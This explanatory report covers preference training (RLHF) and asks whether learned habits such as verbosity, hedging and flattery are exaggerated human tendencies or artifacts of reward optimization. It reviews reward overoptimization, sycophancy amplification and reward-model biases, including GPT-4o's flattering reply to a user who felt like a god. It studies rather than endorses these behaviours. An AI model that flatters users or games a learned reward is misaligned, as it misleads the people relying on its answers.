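# Whether habits learned from human feedback are exaggerated human tendencies or new products of optimization

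## How preference training changes what a model writes

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts out as a *base model*, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further so that it answers people instead of just continuing their text. Much of this further training is *preference training*, which raises the probability of responses that people, or models standing in for them, judge better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

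After preference training, models tend to write at length and flatter, and on some accounts they also hedge. This report calls these features habits because they are measurable patterns in a model's responses, and the word implies nothing about intention. People do all of these things too, so training may have exaggerated ordinary human tendencies. It may instead have produced ways of writing that earn a high score but that no person would use in the same circumstances. Following a single question through the stages of training helps show why it is hard to choose between these explanations.

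### A cannonball and a pumpkin

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the method that later researchers treat as standard. They started from the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They asked both models, among other questions, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

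A base model continues a document, and on the internet a question can be followed by an answer, a joke or another question. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, it replied that the pumpkin would pull the ball in and the ball would then bounce off, because pumpkins are strong magnets. They warn that this reply understates the model's ability, because they had not prompted it into a question-answering mode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example from a much stronger base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the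 rights of plant breeders.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations fixes most of this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the kind of response they thought a good assistant should give, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the results, using about 13,000 prompts. Given the pumpkin question, a contractor might well write "The pumpkin would almost certainly burst." The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on text in which an answer always follows a question. It learns to answer routinely, in roughly the contractors' style. It does not learn from demonstrations which of two decent answers is better.

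Raters supply that. For each prompt the contractors saw between four and nine responses, mostly from the model trained on demonstrations, and ranked them. Suppose two of the responses to the pumpkin question were these:

- "It would smash the pumpkin to pieces."
- "That depends on the weight and speed of the ball and on the distance, but the pumpkin would most likely crack or shatter."

Both answers are correct. The short one is quicker to read, while the long one looks more careful, so a rater could reasonably prefer either. OpenAI told raters in its written guidance to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit what one does not know, which would favour the longer answer. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

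### From comparisons to a score

People cannot read every response that a model writes during training, so developers use raters' comparisons to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Training adjusts the reward model to give the higher score to the response that raters preferred, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would pick one response over the other. When the researchers tested reward models on raters whose comparisons were left out of training, the models predicted the rater's choice about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other.

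This data doesn't record why a response won. If answers like the longer one about the pumpkin usually win, the reward model may learn to score answers higher for their caution, their length, or the opening words "That depends", though the raters may have cared about only one of these.

The simplest way to use the score is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This leaves the model itself unchanged. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that best-of-n selection with a language model as the judge consistently improved responses.

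In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human rating the responses as training ran.

This process can move the model far from where it began if left unchecked, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of its starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For InstructGPT, the starting model was the one trained on demonstrations. A response that model would almost never have produced needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. Lambert says that most RLHF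 implementations still include the penalty in 2026, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents the same stages, including the penalty, as the standard paradigm.

The judges used in preference training have changed more than the training method. By 2026, many of them are AI models. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method, at less than a cent per judgment compared with a dollar or more for a human one. However, *CDRRM* (2026) notes that AI judges are sensitive to the length of answers and the order in which they appear.

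After this training, InstructGPT answered the pumpkin question by saying there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. It listed the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin, the velocity and force of impact, and the distance before saying that the pumpkin might fall over, crack or be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode, and they listed the answer among the model's simple mistakes. They had picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, so the example does not show how common such answers were.

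### Verbosity, flattery, hedging

That answer is a case of *hedging*, or qualifying a claim more than the evidence calls for. In one line, it would be "It is hard to say for certain what a cannonball does to a pumpkin."

*Verbosity* is using more words than a question needs, such as answering a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with the figure and three paragraphs on air pressure. Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, both from the model Tülu 3. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After preference training, it gave much the same information in numbered lists with bold headings and added sections on applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a training method that corrects for length. Lambert's explanation is that many people who judge answers quickly find the longer one more thorough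 or trustworthy, and the model learns to match the average rater.

*Flattery* is praise or agreement that the user's words do not merit. Researchers usually write about sycophancy, the broader tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". According to *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's book, expert testers had said the update "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

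All three definitions involve excess. A beginner may need a long answer, and a doctor ought to hedge about a drug that few patients have taken, so a rater who prefers the longer or more cautious of two responses is often right. The preference becomes a problem when training extends it to questions where it no longer makes sense.

Lambert counts hedging, sycophancy and verbosity among the signs of *overoptimization*, which means continuing to raise the reward model's score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or started to fall. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones of the same kind. An overoptimized model scores higher even on new prompts, but the score only approximates what people want.

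*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a controlled experiment on what happens when a language model is optimized for a learned reward score. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold standard. This model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of these learned reward models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the learned model's score kept rising. A KL penalty did not prevent this. In their setup it worked much like stopping the training early, although they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Because a model stood in for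 the human raters, the study is better evidence of how a learned score diverges from its source than of what real raters would have thought of the text.

### Two readings of the same habit

The term "overoptimization" describes a gap between score and quality but doesn't explain where the high-scoring, low-quality writing comes from. Lambert considers it an open research question which errors in training lead to which failures.

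A habit learned from human feedback may be an *amplified tendency*, something people already do in comparable writing that training has made more frequent or stronger. It may also be a *new artifact*, a product of training on reward with no counterpart in comparable human writing. Some cases are easy to classify. Lambert mentions models that learn to give long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. This is an amplified tendency, since plenty of people write at length and with too much confidence. Lambert also mentions models that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model, which is a new artifact because people don't write this way.

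InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin is harder to classify. It may be an amplified human tendency, since people often hedge, and "it depends" is an ordinary way to begin an answer about physics. Ouyang and colleagues think that their raters, who were told to reward humility, may have tended to reward hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the habit came from people's instructions and choices, and the model hedges more often than people do.

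But it is difficult to imagine a person giving that answer. Someone who knows what a cannonball is does not begin by calling its effect on a pumpkin unpredictable and then work through the density of the ball. People mostly hedge when they are unsure or when a mistake would have consequences for them, and neither applies here. A person could write any sentence in the answer, yet the whole seems out of place. The form of the hedging is old, but the setting looks new, and perhaps the degree does too. Anyone who claims that a habit is an artifact has to specify whether they mean its form, its setting, its degree or how often it occurs, because the same answer can seem human in one of these respects and not in another.

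The example cannot settle the matter. Ouyang and colleagues did not test their suspicion about the raters. They also compared InstructGPT's answer only with GPT-3's, not with one from the model trained only on demonstrations. The contractors who wrote those demonstrations worked under guidance from the same researchers, so some of the hedging could have been in place before any reward model existed.

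Whether these habits are exaggerated human tendencies or new products of optimization matters beyond style, because people use the answer as evidence about what strategies models will find when trained on reward. If even heavily rewarded habits are exaggerated human ones, that lends some support to the idea that a model pretrained on human text will explore only human-like strategies. If some of them have no human counterpart, reward can evidently lead a model to behaviour its pretraining text would not have suggested. Lambert has described post-training in general as amplifying valuable behaviours the base model already has, but he now expects that view to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for frontier models that spend far more computation on reinforcement learning.

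## What selection by reward can amplify and what it can create

In an idealized version of RLHF, an exact formula gives the trained model in terms of only the starting model and the reward. This formula is probably the best argument for describing training as amplification. Real training departs from it in ways that affect whether a habit counts as new.

### Reweighting the starting model

Take a single prompt. The starting model gives every possible response some probability, and training is free to replace these probabilities with any others. It picks the ones that maximize

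average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where β (beta) measures how hard training pushes towards reward. A large β makes the penalty cheap. (Papers differ on this convention. In *EXACT* (2026), for instance, β multiplies the penalty, so a large β there means weak pressure.)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses drawn from the new distribution. Suppose training has found the best distribution, and consider moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. The move can't raise the objective, or the distribution would not have been the best. So every response must offer the same return at the margin, which means that reward − (1/β) × log(new / old) has the same value for all of them. Rearranging gives

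new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* contains the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, along with the observation that the objective has only one maximum.

Suppose a model has only two answers to the question about the cannonball and the pumpkin, a blunt one it gives 80% of the time and a hedged one it gives 20% of the time. If the hedged answer scores one point higher and β is 1, the formula multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, and its share rises from 20% to about 40%. Two answers with the same reward would keep the same ratio of probabilities at any value of β, and an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

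The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it a Bayesian interpretation, in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and training updates the prior on that evidence. On this view, the trained model is the starting model with more probability on the responses that the reward favors.

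That old model has usually been trained on demonstrations, as InstructGPT's was, so a habit it "already had" may have come from those demonstrations rather than from the pretraining text.

### When a habit grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to work out when training makes a habit more common. Their first theorem covers any measurable feature of a response:

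change in the habit = Cov(habit, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, is calculated over the starting model's own responses. So a habit grows exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger weights.

For a habit that a response either has or lacks, the result becomes more concrete. If p is the share of the starting model's responses that have the habit, then

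change in p = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among responses with the habit and M₀ is the same average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is evenly split, about 0.05 when the habit appears in 5% of responses, and almost nothing when the habit is nearly absent or nearly universal. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident of its answer regardless of what the user believes gives training very little agreement to amplify.

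Under weak pressure the expression simplifies again, to β × p(1 − p) × (the difference in mean reward between responses with the habit and those without it). Researchers can measure this version most easily, but the change it predicts may reverse under strong pressure. In an example that follows a construction in the paper's appendix, every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of correcting answers score 0, and the other 1% score 10. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 0.1 it becomes more common. By β = 0.5 it becomes less common, because exp(β × 10) is then so large that the few excellent corrections outweigh agreement's higher average.

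A version of the theorem also holds for best-of-n, with a power of each response's rank in place of exp(β × reward). This version describes the procedure exactly and doesn't assume idealized training.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace a reward's bias toward agreement to the comparisons raters make between responses. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they show that the reward can come to favour one side only through comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing response. If the average is positive, agreement gets the higher mean reward, and if it is negative, correction does.

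Log-odds give heavy losses a lot of weight, so winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher mean reward. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons but has a lower mean reward than correction.

The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices can be reproduced by giving each response a single score. When no such scores exist, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee the result only if the raters' bias exceeds an error term. They suggest that raters may prefer agreeing responses because these feel more supportive or because the raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, but did not test this.

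Their experiments concern the later steps. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 using public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

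On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?". The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the results do not support the claim that reward always pushes towards flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also concludes from this work that whether reward pushes towards or away from flattery depends on bias in the comparison data.

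The two instructions probably changed more than agreement. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect preferences about style.

Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts by whether agreement received the higher reward, then applied best-of-n to a different model without telling it whether to agree. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it received the higher reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This test is weaker than it may appear, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. It does provide evidence that a gap measured on responses written under instruction also applies to another model's ordinary responses. They also found more agreement in a version of that model trained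 with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, than in the version before it. That comparison involves only one pair of models, and the measurements of flattery in deployed systems are separate evidence.

### Three worked cases

The formula behaves very differently depending on how common a habit is to begin with, which some invented numbers make clear.

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers open by praising the question. These answers all score higher than the rest by the same amount, and β times that amount is 3. The odds of praise start at 5 to 95 and rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so praise now opens about 51% of answers. The weak-pressure version predicts about 19%, so this example is well outside the range where that version works. Best-of-n would reach the same 51% with only 14 draws if answers with praise always outscored answers without it.

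*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a model under training as "discovering" that agreement is a reliable path to reward, and classes this as exploitation. But when a habit already appears in 5% of answers, the model has very little to discover. Under the formula, selection can raise that share to half without anything more.

Suppose instead that the habit appears in only one in a million answers, such as ending every paragraph with the same irrelevant word. With the same advantage of 3, its frequency rises to about 1 in 50,000, a twentyfold increase like the one in the odds of praise, but no user would notice it. An advantage of about 14 would bring the habit to half of all answers, but only if it appeared during training. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that a response with probability s appears at least once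 in n independent draws as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million habit, an even chance of seeing it at least once requires about 693,000 draws.

The third case is length. Suppose a model's answers are normally distributed, with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 60, and each additional word adds 0.1 to β × reward. Each extra word then raises a response's weight by about 10%, and 360 extra words raise it by a factor of several thousand trillion. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted by the variance times the tilt, which here is 3,600 × 0.1, or 360 words. The new average is 560 words, six standard deviations above the old one. The starting model would have written an answer at least that long about once in a billion attempts, even though every sentence in it could be ordinary.

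The KL penalty is a poor guide to which of these changes a reader would find strange. For a shift of a bell curve, the divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, a calculation that appears in *ReFORM* (2026). The divergence is 18 for the change in length and would be 13.8 for making the one-in-a-million habit universal. By this measure, overlong answers made of ordinary sentences are further from the starting model than answers in which every paragraph ends with an irrelevant word.

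### Form, rate, setting and degree

The three cases help to separate the senses in which a habit can be new.

A habit is new in *form* if nothing like it appears in the writing it is compared with. The irrelevant word at the end of each paragraph is close to this. A habit is new in *rate* if it is familiar but unusually frequent. Many people occasionally praise a question, for example, but doing so in every second reply would seem odd. A habit is new in *degree* if the model does something familiar to an extent that it almost never did before, as with the 560-word answers. Simple reweighting can easily produce a new rate or degree. Producing a new form this way is much harder, because a pattern with almost no probability needs an enormous advantage to become common.

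A habit is new in *setting* when it is common in one situation and appears in another where it doesn't belong, as in InstructGPT's cautious answer about the pumpkin. The formula also accounts for this poorly. It applies to each prompt separately, so the result depends on how common the habit already was on that prompt. Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its answers about drug interactions and in 0.1% of its answers about pumpkins. An advantage of 3 for hedging on both raises the first rate to about 90% and the second to about 2%.

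If a trained model routinely hedges about pumpkins, there is probably another cause. The reward may favour hedging even more strongly on such questions, or the habit may have spread from other prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes it more cautious about drugs can also make it more cautious about pumpkins. The idealized derivation rules this out because it lets training choose the probabilities for each prompt independently.

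### Why non-zero probability settles nothing

The starting model gave nearly every possible text a non-zero probability, so the fact that it could already have written a particular text is little evidence against a claim of novelty. Wu and colleagues point out that the softmax function, the last step of a language model, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Unless the developers block some tokens, every finite string has a positive probability, including a page of random letters. If each of 100 tokens in a row has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

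*ReFORM* includes a short proof that if a trained model's KL divergence from its starting model is finite, the trained model gives zero probability to any output the starting model ruled out. But if the starting model gives every output some probability, even the most bizarre output of a badly overtrained model is consistent with this guarantee.

It is more useful to ask whether the starting model produces something often enough for anyone to find it. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as accessible to a model only if the model's chance of answering correctly is above some threshold. In practice, they check whether at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because even after 8,192 failures and no successes, the model's true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700.

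Researchers compared models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers against their starting models, giving both many attempts at each problem. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, one trained model got 96% right in a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle both solved all of them. Training made the model much more likely to solve these puzzles on a given attempt without adding to the set it could solve. Over all the tasks tested, a later version of the trained model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved within the allowed number of attempts, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of what training did in these experiments fits the description of amplification, with some narrowing of the range of problems solved. These figures don't transfer directly to habits of style, which are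 rather different from reasoning problems with one right answer.

### Whether optimization only amplifies

Shapira and colleagues write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and that the source of the biases must therefore lie in the learned reward. Their theorem supports this as a claim about what sets the direction of change. If a habit is unrelated to reward, its covariance with reward is zero and training does not change its frequency. The quoted sentence does not mean, more broadly, that training produces only behaviour the starting model already showed.

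The formula assumes that the starting model gives some probability to every response under consideration and that training reaches the exact optimum. Neither assumption keeps the trained model close to the starting model's usual behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as the penalty vanishes, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting model supports, a set that for a softmax includes nearly all strings. A string with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would dominate if β times its reward advantage went much above 691. So ideal training with a weak enough penalty would produce whatever text the reward model rates highest, however unlike human writing it might be. Real training usually can't do this in one step, because it learns only from responses it samples. This reliance on sampling, which the formula leaves out, keeps the trained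 model near the starting model's usual behaviour.

Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that PPO and similar algorithms optimize approximations of the idealized objective, and Shapira and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has about the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In that case the result depends on the path training took as well as on where it would have ended up.

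The path matters because each round of training samples responses from the model that the previous round produced. Suppose a behaviour has three parts, and each part appears in 1 of 100 responses that contain the parts before it. The complete behaviour then appears in one response in a million. If only the complete behaviour is rewarded, training will almost certainly never sample it. But if the first part is rewarded by itself, a batch of 512 responses will contain about five examples, and training can make that part routine. The second part then appears in about 1 response in 100, and the process repeats. After three stages, the model regularly produces the complete behaviour. This is consistent with the reweighting formula, because the rewarded intermediate steps let a limited sampler reach what an ideal optimizer could have reached at once.

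*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports something very similar. The researchers invented a programming syntax based on an old browser game about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have been in any model's training data. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed, since every attempt earned zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model began to improve, but complete solutions stayed extremely rare. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

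The starting model might still have been able to solve these puzzles on rare occasions. Even if none of its 12,800 attempts succeeded, its average success rate could still have been about 1 in 4,000. For practical purposes, though, the skill was missing before training and reliable afterwards, and whether it appeared depended on whether training rewarded partial progress. Sun and colleagues also found that their trained models did fairly well on harder or recombined versions of familiar tasks but kept failing on those that needed a qualitatively different approach.

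In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on one hard problem at a time, in 50 rounds of 512 attempts. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds on one type of chip, and the trained model's best ran in 1,161. Over the 50 rounds, the whole distribution of attempts shifted towards faster programs. The gains can't be credited to repeated training alone, because the method also restarted attempts from earlier good solutions and its objective favoured the single best result over the average. Still, they show how much attempts can improve when each round builds on the last and the reward reflects small improvements.

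In both studies the reward came from running programs, whereas preference training uses a learned score. But a learned score can also rise slightly when an answer is slightly longer or more flattering, so training does not have to find the extreme version by luck. In the example about length, the starting model never needs to produce a 560-word answer. About one in six of its answers already exceeds 260 words. Once that length is typical, one in six exceeds 320. When 320 becomes the average, four more steps of 60 words bring it to 560.

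Best-of-n can't keep increasing length in this way, because it draws every answer from the same unchanged model. The longest of 25,600 answers from the starting model would probably have about 440 words, while reinforcement learning could divide the same number of draws into 50 rounds and produce answers well over that length.

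## Writers, raters and reward models as sources of a habit

A reward model that scores each extra word slightly higher will make a chat model's answers longer, wherever its preference for length came from. Calling the result an exaggerated human tendency could mean that people write long answers or that they like to read them. These are separate claims, since office workers, for example, write many long emails that their recipients don't want.

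Suppose a chat model opens too many of its answers with "Great question!" The habit may come from *writers*. Panel speakers and podcast guests often say this, and the base model may have learned it from transcripts. It may come from *raters*, who perhaps slightly prefer answers that compliment the question. In that case the raters have a bias and the reward model learned it correctly. Or it may come from an error in the *reward model*. Perhaps the raters didn't care about the compliment, but the answers that contained it also happened to be more complete, and the reward model learned to reward the compliment instead of the completeness.

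These sources can combine, but only evidence about writers shows whether a habit has a counterpart in human writing, because raters can like something that hardly anyone writes. Few people would answer a friend's question about exercise with a bulleted list under bold headings, but many might choose that answer over a plain paragraph if a survey offered both. A bias like this comes from people but could still give a model a new habit.

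The theorem by Shapira and colleagues traces a reward's bias to raters' comparisons, but it assumes unlimited data, which rules out mistakes introduced by the reward model itself. Experiments are needed to show whether real reward models introduce such mistakes.

### Changing one feature at a time

One way to trace a habit to its source is to change one feature of a response, keep everything else the same, and have people choose between the two versions while a reward model scores them. This is a better test than counting which responses win, because a long answer may win for its information rather than its length. If people prefer the changed version and the reward model scores it higher, the reward model probably learned a real rater bias. If only the reward model scores it higher, the preference is a reward-model error. If neither happens, the habit must come from somewhere else, perhaps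 the demonstrations or the pretraining text.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chat models. For agreement, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language processing research, where a vague answer is plainly bad.

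GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature. Rewriting also changes small things like rhythm and word choice, so comparing the exaggerated version with the original would have mixed these changes with the one under study. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and they compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise. The machine judges were four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 comparisons.

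Across the five features, the mean correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The averages hide large differences between features. The table's last column comes from a sample of 2,500 comparisons in the reward models' training data and covers only pairs in which only one response had the feature. Its figures for length, agreement and vagueness are calculated from counts that Bharadwaj and colleagues published.

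| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it | Training labels favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 46% |
| List structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Agreement | about 50% | slightly less than people | 47% |
| Vagueness | much less than the models | about 61% | 4% |

The preference for lists looks like a rater bias. People usually chose the version with a list, reward models usually scored it higher, and the two differed on only 12.6% of pairs. The preferences for length and jargon look more like reward-model errors, since people usually rejected the longer or more technical version.

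The reward models chose the agreeing answer about as often as people did, which Bharadwaj and colleagues read as mirroring a human tendency. But the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of individual pairs. Two judges who each picked the agreeing answer at random half the time would differ on 50%. So the reward models were not much better than chance at predicting when people would prefer agreement. Training against such a reward could produce flattery where people don't want it, even if the overall rate of agreement looks human.

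The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and these chat models chose the agreeing answer roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who uses such judges in preference training could train a model to favor agreement in a way that human raters' choices would not have.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that ordinary training magnifies slight imbalances in the data. This fits the results for lists and jargon, which the training labels favoured, but not for length. The longer response won slightly less than half the time in the sample of training data, yet reward models trained on that data favoured longer answers. A reward model that merely exaggerated its labels would have favoured shorter ones.

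The discrepancy is even larger for vagueness, but that test may not have isolated vagueness. In the paper's printed example, the specific answer is in paragraphs and the vague one is a bulleted list, so some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

GPT-4o's instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which encourages padding. People disliked the padding, but the human figure for length is weak evidence of how they judge longer answers that contain more information. The judges could also call a tie, which a reward model can't. The paper's formula counts anything short of a human majority for the exaggerated version as a vote against it, so part of the gap may be indifference.

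The preferences were fairly easy to train away. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 1,500 comparisons in which a padded, jargon-heavy or vague answer lost. Afterward, the models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the jargon-heavy version about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%. Their score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by less than one point, so weakening these preferences evidently did little harm to their other judgments. However, disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.6 points. The models now chose long answers at a rate closer to people's, but they agreed with people only slightly more about which long answers to choose.

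### When features travel together

The results for length differ when people choose between responses in ordinary use. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users had picked the better of two responses. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred responses and 32% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were also somewhat more common in preferred responses.

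People chose longer answers in the Arena and shorter ones in the controlled test. Both results can be right, because a longer answer in the Arena often comes from a better model or covers more of the question, while the extra words in the controlled pairs added almost nothing. Length and content rise together in choices like those in the Arena, so a reward model trained on them has to learn from other comparisons which of the two mattered.

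Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has a preference for emojis and links that people don't share. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of the responses that people preferred and 0.62% of the ones they rejected. The paper's abstract groups human evaluators with the judges that favour emojis, but the results do not support this.

They then built 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, identical except for that formatting, and gave them to seven preference models. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. Among the other six models, the rate for emojis ran from 15% to 97%, which is hard to explain if they all accurately learned the same human taste. No people judged these pairs. There is therefore controlled evidence that raters like lists themselves, but the only human evidence for bold text is counts, which may reflect stronger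 models using more of it.

### Where a reward model gets its own preferences

A very small part of the training data can greatly increase a reward model's preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 57.5% of the time and the list version 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the only difference was bold text and the bold version won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold rose to 88%. The same proportion of list examples raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The added comparisons probably had so much influence because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them.

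Chat models that the researchers trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no formatted answers. The effect was stronger when the chat model kept writing new responses for scoring than when it learned from a single fixed batch, as one would expect if each round of training starts from the habits learned in the previous one.

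Reward models can also have preferences that don't come from the labels they were trained on. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of the original model's biases. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

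Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement relatively higher and those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, across 54 versions of the prompt. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data.

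If a reward model favours something that its raters did not, the preference may still have come from people, through the text used to pretrain the underlying model, so it isn't necessarily an error that the reward model introduced. Pretraining might also explain why the Skywork-trained models favoured length when their labels didn't, although neither study tested this.

Other errors are much harder to trace to human writing. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes possible biases and refines them over many rounds. The method showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing. Hardly anyone adds stray spaces to improve an answer, so a chat model trained heavily on this reward could plausibly develop a habit that is new in form. The same reward model also often favours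 hallucinated content, which is closer to a human habit because people make things up too.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work to remove them. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. A chat model trained on a reward model with this bias would learn to write like another language model, and comparing it with human raters or writers would not reveal where the style came from.

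### "Delve" and its relatives

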